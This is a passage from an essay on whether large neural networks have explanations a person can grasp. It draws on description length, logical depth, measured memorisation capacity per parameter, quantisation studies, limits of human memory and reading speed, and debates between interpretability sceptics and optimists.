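But the list of facts takes up nearly all of this length, as with the network that had memorised a telephone directory. The inequality limits how briefly we can record everything a network has learned, but it gives us no reason to think that the mechanism for storing and finding those facts needs a long description.

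The constant we left out can also matter, because it includes the length of the fixed program that turns an explanation into probabilities. If this program contained an encyclopedia, "It answers as the encyclopedia does" would be a short and faithful explanation of a network that had memorised the encyclopedia. Human readers also bring a great deal of knowledge to an explanation, so a description's length means little unless we know what its reader already knows.

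Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate how complex the answers to real questions are. They suspect that the complexity is high, because nobody managed to generate good text by computer before large language models, and if a short program could do it, someone might have found it. The game of Go gives a reason to doubt this inference.

### A short recipe that takes too long to follow

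The rules of Go fit on a page. A short program could play it perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. The program would never finish on any real computer, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The best moves in a million positions therefore have a total complexity of perhaps a few thousand bits, the length of this program. Go is a simple environment by Suzuki and Wang's measure, yet no program beat a leading professional until 2016. Decades of failure to write a good program were not evidence that the best moves were complex in this sense.

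The programs that now play Go well contain trained networks, some of which learned entirely by self-play. Such a network starts with random parameters and plays against itself, and training adjusts the parameters to favour moves that lead to wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017, without any human games.

Everything in a network like this follows from the rules, the training code and the number that starts the random number generator. Suppose that these take up 5,000 lines of 40 characters, or 1.6 million bits, and that the network has 20 million parameters of 32 bits, or 640 million bits. The recipe is then 400 times shorter than the network, and anyone who runs it again gets the same parameters. (In practice, engineers would also have to fix the order in which parallel processors add numbers, because rounding makes the order matter.)

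This recipe meets Suzuki and Wang's definition of a completely faithful explanation, since a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every move. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network made a particular move, because the recipe is the same for every move. Unlike microgpt's recipe, this recipe needs no file of training data, because the program generates its own data. For a large language model, the training text usually takes up more space than the parameters, so the recipe is short only for someone who already has the text.

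Rao equates a function's Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand it. The Go recipe is a clear counterexample. A program's length measures how much information we need to begin with, but not how much work we then have to do.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of that work in 1988. An object's logical depth is the time that a shortest, or nearly shortest, program takes to produce it. The definition includes nearly shortest programs because a few extra bits can sometimes make a program enormously faster.

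| Object | Shortest description | Work needed to produce it | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | Very little | Shallow |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Very little, since the program just copies them out | Shallow |
| A Go network trained by self-play | Much shorter than the network | A long training run, as far as anyone knows | Probably deep |

The zeros and the coin tosses are at opposite extremes of Kolmogorov complexity, but both are shallow. A deep object has a description that takes a long time to unfold. Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", according to which a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. If the Go network is deep, nobody can get from the rules to the network without doing a great deal of computation. The parameters save us from repeating it: with them a computer can choose a move in a fraction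 of a second, whereas with the recipe it would first have to carry out the training. (Computational irreducibility, the absence of any shortcut to a process's outcome, is a closely related idea.)

A long training run doesn't prove that a network is deep. The modular-addition network needed thousands of passes through its training data, but the function it learned has a 72-bit description that runs in an instant. To prove that the Go network is deep, we would have to rule out every fast program of nearly minimal length, and there is no general way to do that.

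Logical depth also does not imply that interpreting a network must take as much computation as training it. Researchers start with the trained parameters, so the computation that produced them is already done. The slow growth law therefore does not rule out a quicker interpretation, although the parameters may still be very hard to understand.

Suzuki and Wang leave running time to future work, but any description that people can use has to be quick to apply as well as short. Go players have some descriptions of this kind. They learn, for example, that the opponent can't capture a group of stones that surrounds two separate empty spaces, known as eyes. This follows from the rules, so it adds nothing to a description that includes them, but it saves a player from searching through all the ways an attack on the group could fail.

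## How much a network holds and how much a person can take in

The more unrelated facts a network has memorised, the longer a completely faithful explanation of it has to be. Experiments can estimate how many bits of such facts a network can hold. This gives a rough size for the description a network might require, which we can compare with how much people can read, hold in mind and remember.

### Bits per parameter

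A parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits on a disk, but only some of that space stores what the network has learned. To measure how much, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people, each with a name, a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, all picked at random from lists of known length. There were 200 cities, for example, so a birth city contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Everything about one person except the name comes to about 48 bits, and the name adds a few more.

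They turned these facts into short biographies and trained language models on them from scratch. They used the probability that a model gave to each right answer to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Networks of very different shapes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters can store the facts about nearly four million people.

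In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random data instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units in which a language model reads and writes text), each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence has no pattern and takes exactly 704 bits to write down. If a network has memorised some of the sequence, it can be used to write the sequence in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the network has stored. They trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences. Each network memorised the small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount it stored eventually stopped rising.

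Morris and colleagues measured a ceiling of about 3.6 bits of stored data per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters doubled the space the parameters took up on disk but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They call these figures lower bounds because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the data.

Three newer measurements show how much measured capacity depends on the set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token test on a network with 2.2 million parameters. It reported 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, so measuring capacity after a short run can badly underestimate the maximum. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found a much lower capacity in small transformers given equations with random answers. *How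 Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly.

| Measurement | What the network memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, 100 exposures | about 1 |
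| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, longest training | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to equations | 0.785 |

Basareh and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the earlier work because they found that the number of facts a network can store grows exponentially with its width. Their network needed only 4,617 parameters to store 49,920 facts, not counting its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. But every person or thing in their data had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts and ended up with 99% of the parameters. When they counted all the parameters, the figure was again about 2 bits per parameter.

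What these rates mean for real knowledge is less settled. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues' very different estimate that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Basareh and colleagues attribute this partly to short training. Lu and colleagues trained their networks for 50 to 200 passes through the data, although their own analysis suggested that the networks would have kept learning for about 1,000.

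Whatever the exact rate, a language model has far too little capacity to memorise its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per token, so most of what it learned must be regularities that many passages share. In their own experiments with real text, networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to do better on unseen text. A network may also leave some of its capacity unused. Song and Ye found that small networks often learned the rule for modular division without first memorising the training examples, although they estimated that the networks had enough capacity to do so.

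### How far a network can shrink

A second way to find out how much of a network matters is to discard parts of it. Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of a few values, 16 with 4 bits or four with 2 bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. At about 5 bits per parameter, the model was roughly 65% smaller than the 16-bit original and scored slightly higher on average, though the difference in score may well be noise. Scores fell most in the most aggressive 3-bit versions.

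Other tests give a similar limit. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models keep most of their performance at 4 bits and often decline broadly at 2, while results at 3 bits depend on the task, the method and the size of the model. Small models and hard reasoning problems allow less compression. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), most reasoning scores of Qwen3-30B, a model from Alibaba, fell by less than 4 points at 4 bits, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B did far worse on a mathematics competition. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) examines how best to use a fixed number of bits, which can hold twice as many parameters at 4 bits each as at 8. The 4-bit models were the most accurate on altered trivia questions.

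So networks start to fail roughly when the space per parameter approaches the 2 to 4 bits they can fill. This agreement is suggestive, but rounding does more damage in tests of pure recall. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits lost none of their networks' knowledge, whereas rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) used a similar set of biographies and networks of up to 50 million parameters. Rounding to 4 bits after training left about a tenth of the stored knowledge at best, and rounding to fewer bits left no measurable knowledge.

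Networks that Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained at low precision from the start kept more capacity, but not reliably. One group, whose parameters could take only three values, had 9% of the measured capacity of its 16-bit counterpart, although its perplexity was only 1.58 times as high. They attribute the low capacity to unstable training. A different schedule for the learning rate (the size of the training steps) raised the figure to 24%. The researchers leave open how much knowledge these networks had really lost, since the loss was concentrated in a single unpredictable item, the month of birth.

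Both experiments packed the networks full of random facts. A model trained on ordinary text may have more spare capacity, or ordinary benchmarks may miss the rare facts that disappear first. I don't think the evidence shows which explanation is right.

Pruning removes parameters by setting them to zero. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) pruned up to 60% of the parameters in models with about 175 billion, with a negligible rise in perplexity. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. In *DistilBERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used it to make a language model 40% smaller while keeping 97% of its performance on a set of language tests. These savings are useful to engineers, but they don't bring a large network close to what a person can take in. At 16 bits per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters takes up 16 trillion bits, and an eightfold reduction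 would still leave 2 trillion.

A smaller network isn't necessarily easier to read, either. Compressing a text file removes the repetition that a reader relies on, and the result looks like noise. Something similar may happen in a network. Units are hard to read when features share them, as "blue" and "dog" did in the earlier example, and more features must share if the same number has to fit into fewer units.

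Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to split activations into features, to compare the features of Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding. At 7 bits the model's perplexity improved slightly, yet 18.7% of the active features no longer behaved as before. At 6 bits only about half survived, even though perplexity still improved by one measure. Pruning damaged largely the same features as rounding. The compressed model may still be as easy to interpret, since an autoencoder trained on it might find equally clear features, but an explanation of the original model may not be true of the compressed copy, even if the two behave alike. Distillation carries the same risk, because the student is a new network that may reach the same answers in another way.

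### Four chunks and ten bits a second

People have much tighter limits. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments in which people had no chance to rehearse or regroup what they had seen or heard. They could hold about four items in mind, typically three to five. Cowan's unit is the chunk, a group of elements that a person already treats as one thing. For most people, twelve letters are twelve chunks if they are random but three if they spell three familiar words.

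The difficulty of an explanation therefore depends on the reader. The second step of the circle method for modular addition combines two angles, using two formulas that contain four products in total. A reader who knows trigonometry can hold all of that in mind as "add the angles", but a reader who doesn't will be unable to hold even the first formula.

Working memory limits how much a person can think about at once, but a person can keep reading for years. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. They estimate similar rates for memory contests, solving a Rubik's cube blindfold and playing video games, whereas the senses take in something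 like a billion bits a second.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object in *The Brain Works at More than 10 Bits per Second* that such tasks leave out most of what the brain controls, such as the constant adjustments that keep a person upright. That is a fair criticism of 10 bits a second as a figure for the whole brain, but it matters less here because understanding an explanation does not depend on those adjustments.

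Estimates based on language are slightly higher. The reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use works out at 127 bits a second, but this counts 8 bits per character. At one bit per character, it is about 16 bits a second. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, measured speech in 17 languages and found a rate of about 39 bits a second. They accounted only for how well each syllable predicts the next, so the true figure is probably lower.

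People also forget most of what they take in. Landauer (1986) estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* that an adult's long-term memory holds around a billion bits. That is about as much as a network of 300 to 500 million parameters can hold, though the estimate is old and rough.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

These limits appear in experiments with models far simpler than a language model. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people short lists of if-then rules that recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Depending on the task, people worked out what the rules would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or said whether it would change if one of the facts changed. More complex rules slowed people down but changed their accuracy much less. New concepts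 defined within the rules slowed them more than extra length did. With the rules in front of them, people could follow a longer explanation if they took more time.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants in all for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. The models predicted the prices of New York apartments by multiplying each of several features, such as floor area, by a fixed number and adding up the results. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight features, and some were shown the multipliers while others saw only the prediction. People who saw the multipliers of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output for a new apartment.

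The ability we have been calling grasp seems to weaken somewhere between two numbers and eight. People who could see inside a model were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as those it made about an apartment with far too many bathrooms for its size. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted them from what was odd about the apartment.

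Explanations of single outputs have a mixed record too. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict a classifier's output before and after seeing explanations of its earlier decisions. Most of the explanation methods they tested did not clearly improve people's predictions. People's ratings of an explanation's quality also did not indicate whether it had helped them, which is a reason to test people's understanding instead of asking them about it.

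### Thousands of years of reading

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters can hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. A person who takes in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day absorbs 576,000 bits a day, or about 210 million a year. At that rate, a person would need roughly 9,500 to 17,000 years to take in everything the network can hold.

| Network | Bits it can hold | Years at 10 bits a second | Years at 39 bits a second |
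|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 to 25 billion | 67 to 120 | 17 to 31 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 to 3.6 trillion | 9,500 to 17,000 | 2,400 to 4,400 |

Even at the fastest rate in the table, a person would need far more than a lifetime to take in the larger network, and by Landauer's estimate, retaining it all would require the memories of at least 2,000 people. The smaller network is close to the amount one person could read in a lifetime if they did nothing else and forgot nothing.

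There are two good reasons not to treat these numbers as the time needed to understand a network. First, they extrapolate from much smaller networks. The largest that Morris and colleagues used to measure capacity had 20 million parameters, 50,000 times fewer than a trillion. More importantly, capacity is the most a network can store, measured on data with no pattern in it. The modular-addition network has room for 450,000 to 820,000 bits, which would take 13 to 23 hours to read, but the expression for what it computes, (a+b)%113, takes seven seconds. Where a large language model falls between these extremes is unknown, and this may differ from one part of its behaviour to another.

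The calculation also doesn't account for what readers already know, and it counts facts they don't need. Someone who doesn't know that Paris is the capital of France can still understand how a network retrieves that fact.

### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, gives a reason to think that taking everything in would be the wrong goal anyway. He compares himself with his logic students on exam day. They may be able to recite more than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised, but he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. Another student he knew had learned an entire proof by heart and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

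Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding consists in being able to rebuild the details from a small core. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. By this standard, someone who already knows what a network does, and has a copy of the telephone directory it memorised, would not understand the network any better after learning the directory by heart.

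One objection is that some compression brings no understanding, as when a computer stores a proof by noting which strings of symbols repeat. Wilkenfeld replies that compression counts only if a person can use it. His definition covers both the representation and the process for unpacking it, and that process has to run in a human mind. This requirement rules out the short recipe for a Go network.

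Another objection is that people seem to understand some things without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. He grants that she has some understanding, but points out that his wife, who has sat through such meetings, can work out much more from the same sentence. A description, like a chunk, conveys more to a reader who already knows more.

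The four-chunk limit doesn't fix how complicated a thing people can learn to think about, because training can increase how much each chunk holds. In a classic study, *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions from real games to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to put the pieces back from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Years of practice had taught him to see groups of pieces as single units, but his memory was no better in general.

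*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examines, in four steps, whether people can acquire new chunks from a network. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

1. Find candidate concepts. These are directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate the lines of play it prefers from worse ones.

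2. Keep the concepts that can be taught. A weaker version of the network trains on positions that illustrate a concept, and the concept passes if this helps with positions it has not seen.

3. Keep the concepts that are new. They have to fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit games between humans.

4. Turn what is left into chess puzzles and try them on people.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first.

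This is encouraging, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. If the two rounds were equally hard and nobody had learned anything, all four would still improve by luck about one time in sixteen. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. They learned from examples without being told what the concept was, so they may have gained a skill they could not put into words.

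The result is also little evidence about AlphaZero as a whole. The second step had already discarded every concept that a weaker network could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters saw only concepts that had proved teachable. Being able to solve puzzles that illustrate a few concepts also does not mean being able to predict the program's moves in general. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that people cannot grasp a network's knowledge merely because the network is stronger than they are, at least if they have a lifetime of chess experience.

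## The argument that no graspable description exists

A few grandmasters have learned a few of AlphaZero's concepts, but that leaves open whether anyone could grasp a description of everything a capable network does. The case that nobody could has four premises:

1. The world that a capable network deals with is full of detail that follows from no rule.
2. A network can't perform well without storing that detail.
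3. A faithful description of the network has to include the detail too.
4. Nobody can grasp a description that long.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording start with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short list for Go, although people have long tried to distil the game into instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording think a full list would be too long for anyone to know, and that the importance of its rules would have a heavy tail. This means that however many rules a player had learned, the rest would still improve their play a good deal.

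Suppose the list has a million rules. If each rule is worth half as much as the one before it, the first ten provide 99.9% of the total value. But if the nth rule is worth 1/n as much as the first, the first ten provide 20% and the first thousand 52%. A short summary of a heavy-tailed list like the second therefore leaves out much of what makes the player good.

Lillicrap and Kording also point to the number of possible games of Go, which they put at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ even if players consider only reasonable moves. This is weaker evidence, because a game with that many possibilities can still have a simple strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim with three heaps of 2,000 counters has more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible games, but perfect play needs only one rule: write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number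 of ones in every column. The best evidence that Go has no short list of rules is that nobody has found one.

Lillicrap and Kording's other example is what people know about balloons. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle, so people have to learn them. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. At only a kilobyte per category, that knowledge comes to 240 million bits, which would take more than a year to read at 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day.

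The argument requires facts that don't follow from any rule, and the facts about balloons are like this. Good moves in Go do follow from short rules, but people have no quick way to find them. So a network may need a great many shortcuts even when the world it deals with is simple.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret, whatever its design, because people write about everything that exists and much that doesn't. This is plausible but untested, since nobody has built another kind of model that predicts text as well.

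### A paragraph for a terabyte

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with the size of the networks. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. They think such an explanation is unlikely to exist, because it would suggest that engineers could replace the model with a vastly smaller one.

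Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in a 2018 interview. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks with people, who often can't explain their own choices. A driver may be unable to say why she chose one parking space over the one next to it, because many small influences affected her choice. They call this tacit knowledge, after Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". But the driver can't inspect her own neurons, whereas researchers can inspect every activation in a network. Her inability to explain her choice is therefore weak evidence that an outside observer with full access would fail too.

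The claim that a short explanation would make the large model unnecessary assumes that a computer could run the explanation, but many good explanations can't be run. Bushnaq writes in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, much as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. He wants the equivalent of a basic understanding of combustion engines, not a description of every plate and cable. An explanation of combustion engines can't replace the car.

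Bushnaq sets a higher standard, since he ultimately wants a sketch of a program that he could write by hand and that could talk. One commenter on his post suggests that the principles might be enough, perhaps with a machine that could talk in a toy language. Another doubts that the sketch exists, and guesses that there may be a short account that is mostly unilluminating and a tremendously complex one that would be illuminating to anyone who fully understood it.

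Sometimes a short explanation makes a network unnecessary. For every practical purpose, (a+b)%113 replaces the modular-addition network, and that is no reason to doubt the expression. To rule out a similar result for a large model, we would need evidence that nobody can simplify the model that much. The limits of pruning and rounding are not such evidence. These methods shrink networks by a few times, not a billion times, but they would never have reduced the modular-addition network's 227,000 parameters to nine characters either.

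Hinton's remark about pedestrians has the same gap as Suzuki and Wang's inference from the failure to write a good text generator, because people can fail to find a short method that exists. Bushnaq's example is the fast Fourier transform, an efficient way to break a signal into frequencies, which nobody knew until someone invented it.

### Facts and the machinery that uses them

Even if a network stores a great deal of arbitrary detail, an explanation may not have to repeat it. This came up in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), a public debate between Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who is sceptical of interpretability, and Bushnaq. Segerie points out that strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and that what they memorise may have no short description. The same might be true of a chess network.

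Bushnaq agrees that networks store some things this way but thinks these are the easy parts to understand, because researchers can describe them as a database and set them aside. They can then explain how the rest of the network triggers lookups and uses the results. A description could refer to the table of facts without reproducing it, as with the network that had memorised a telephone directory.

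Lillicrap and Kording also divide a system into compact principles and incompressible data, but their principles are the network's architecture and learning rules, and their data is the training data. That division explains how a network came to be, whereas Bushnaq's would explain how the finished network works.

Some evidence suggests that the facts a model has learned can be separated from the machinery that uses them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes one case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" then leads to "Austin". In principle, the same two steps would work for Chicago, with Illinois and Springfield as the facts. Researchers have also altered a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower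 in Rome, which suggests that they can sometimes change a fact without rebuilding the machinery around it. Partway through training, the modular-addition network contained both memorised answers and the circle method, and Nanda and colleagues could measure the two separately once they knew the algorithm.

The split is much less convincing for recognising pedestrians. Nearly every image is new, so the network has no entry to look up and must weigh shapes, textures and postures. What it has learned about them is part of the machinery. The same is probably true of judging a position in Go. So the facts about balloons may be separable, but separation looks hardest for the skills that Hinton, and Lillicrap and Kording, chose as examples.

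Astronomers once faced a similar mixture. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* cites Tycho Brahe's tables of observations as a reason for optimism, since they would have looked hopeless to an astronomer in 1600 but allowed Johannes Kepler to discover his laws of planetary motion. Yet Brahe also catalogued the positions of about a thousand stars, and no law has replaced that list. Astronomers could tell the planets from the stars by seeing which points of light moved, but nobody has labelled which of a network's parameters hold lists and which carry out something like a law.

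One commenter under Bushnaq's post suspects that every transformer is a vast pile of heuristics, or rules of thumb, except where the task has a neat algorithm. Others propose testing this on models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One such model, with one layer and 21 million parameters, writes mostly grammatical English, but its plots are incoherent. In one of its stories, a girl called Chloe decides to go for a ride and is soon flying through the sky without explanation.

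At first, the commenter who tried this model expected little more than memorised word sequences and simple rules. After reading its stories, he thought that explaining it completely would be a decent research project. Another commenter guessed that a model of this size would turn into tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold only about 9 megabytes, so a lot of that code would have to be repetition. But even 9 megabytes of unrelated rules of thumb would be a lot to understand.

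### An encyclopedia nobody has memorised

People may be able to use an explanation even if it has to be long. Someone who wants to know about balloons can read the encyclopedia article on them without learning the rest of the encyclopedia.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may have a billion or more. A person who read one feature label a second for 16 hours a day would need about 17 months to read 30 million labels and about 48 years to read a billion. People could still use a catalogue of labelled features to answer particular questions, such as which features are active when a model refuses a request, without reading all of it.

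An encyclopedia works because most of its articles make sense on their own, and Bushnaq expects networks to have parts like this. Bushnaq compares a network to a recording of a computer's transistors made by someone who doesn't know what software is running. Everything in the recording seems to affect everything else. Once someone translates it back into program code, it separates into programs, such as a browser and an operating system, that interact rather little and are made of functions a person can understand one at a time.

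If a network's behaviour instead depends on thousands of heuristics that all influence each other, we won't learn much by looking up one of them. A billion features form about 500 million billion pairs, too many for any catalogue to have a useful article on each. So the claim that nobody can grasp a long description depends less on its length than on how many of its parts a person has to consider at once.

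### The exceptions a summary drops

Defenders of the argument say that a summary of a model is not enough. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott write that compressing a model to its core features loses the long tail of edge cases, unusual situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, which are often where the risks are. A description that correctly predicts what a car's vision system will do in 99.9% of a million street scenes is wrong about 1,000 of them, and these could include every scene in which someone is lying in the road.

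Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions. If so, a good summary could make its readers worse at noticing the cases it doesn't cover.

Saying where a description stops applying can reduce this danger. The sentence about the XOR network, for example, was limited to inputs of 0 and 1. This works if the limit can be stated briefly, but in the earlier example of a system that approves a million payments scattered at random, stating the limit would mean listing the exceptions.

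How much the edge cases matter depends on why someone wants the explanation. A regulator who has to rule out forged payments can't use a summary that ignores edge cases. But someone who wants to know how a language model keeps track of who is speaking in a story could learn most of it from an account, even if that account fails on unusual stories. The objection is therefore strong against using short explanations to guarantee safety, but much weaker against the idea that they help people understand a model.

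### Why training may favour simple solutions

The optimists' most technical argument starts from the fact that networks work on inputs they weren't trained on. Bushnaq compares GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with a polynomial of degree 175 billion. If we fitted the polynomial to text from the internet, it would do very badly on new text, because it would amount to a lookup table that uses its full capacity. GPT-3 does well on new text, so he concludes that the function it has learned must be much simpler than we would expect from its number of parameters.

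This is possible because many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. For example, if a model computes y = a × b × x and the right answer is always 6x, then a = 2 and b = 3 works, as do a = 1 and b = 6 and infinitely many other pairs. Only the product of the two parameters matters, so the model is effectively as complex as a model with one parameter. A branch of statistics called singular learning theory measures this effective complexity. According to Bushnaq, training tends to find solutions whose effective complexity is far below the number of parameters. He calls it an additional leap of faith to assume that these solutions also have a simple algorithmic description.

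Segerie said this was probably one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but he pointed out that a short description might still be incomprehensible to humans. A commenter added that a model whose effective size fell from a trillion parameters to 100 million would still be far too large for people to comprehend.

A network that generalises must be simpler than a list of its training examples, but that list is so long that the network could still be too complex for a person to grasp. A million shortcuts, each useful in a million situations, would also generalise. Success on new text therefore rules out a pure lookup table but not a large collection of heuristics.

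A preference for simplicity can also be dangerous, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain. They compare a simple solution that makes some errors with a complex one that fits the data better. Leaving out smaller terms, the theory favours the simple solution as long as

n / ln n < extra complexity of the complex solution / extra loss of the simple one

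where n is the number of training examples. Suppose an exception comes up once in 1,000 examples, and ignoring it costs one unit of loss each time, or 0.001 on average. Suppose also that handling it takes 200 additional independent parameters, which the theory counts as 100 units of complexity. The right-hand side is then 100,000, so the theory favours ignoring the exception until there are about 1.4 million examples. By then the exception has come up about 1,400 times.

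A network that ignored the exception would be easier to explain, and the explanation could be perfectly faithful, but the network would be wrong in the sort of case that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about. The formula describes an idealised form of statistical learning, not gradient descent, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence that real training behaves similarly. In one experiment, small transformers first approached a simpler, general solution and later moved to a more complex one that had memorised the examples.

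### Biology and the insides of stars

Optimists also point to other sciences whose subjects once looked hopeless to understand. Wentworth writes in his book review of Uri Alon's *An Introduction to Systems Biology* that he once saw no reason to expect organisms or deep neural networks to have structure that humans could understand, since nobody designed them to be understandable. Alon's book was a major reason he changed his mind.

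One of Alon's examples is a pattern of three genes that recurs in bacteria. The first gene switches on the second, and the third switches on only when the first two are both active. Because the second gene's product takes time to build up, a brief signal ends before the third gene can start, so the circuit responds only to signals that last. This circuit evolved without a designer, yet it has a short explanation. But a textbook contains the circuits that people have managed to understand, so it can't show what fraction of an organism can be explained this briefly.

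Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be much easier to understand than organisms. His reasons are that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists seem undaunted by their own task. Networks are certainly easier to experiment on. But biologists don't usually claim to grasp a whole organism at once, so their confidence supports the search for partial explanations more than the hope of a single complete one. Potts also concedes that he can't yet point to a case in which interpretability has clearly made AI safer.

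Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues recall the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the interior of a star seems at first sight less accessible than any other region of the universe. Although scientists did come to understand it, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it quite plausible that the degree of understanding needed for safety is out of reach. Lillicrap and Kording allow that understanding large neural networks may prove possible, as many things that once seemed impossible have. They also suggest that researchers might look for a proof that nobody can understand such networks, or that a more intelligent being might succeed where humans fail.

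### What the explanation has to shorten

Comparing the length of an explanation with the size of the parameter file may be a mistake. A commenter under Bushnaq's post, who had worked on formal proofs about the behaviour of small models, says the file's size is the wrong length to use. In the commenter's view, the full explanation of what a network does is a record of every step it takes on every input in its training data, and people understand the network to the extent that they can shorten this record.

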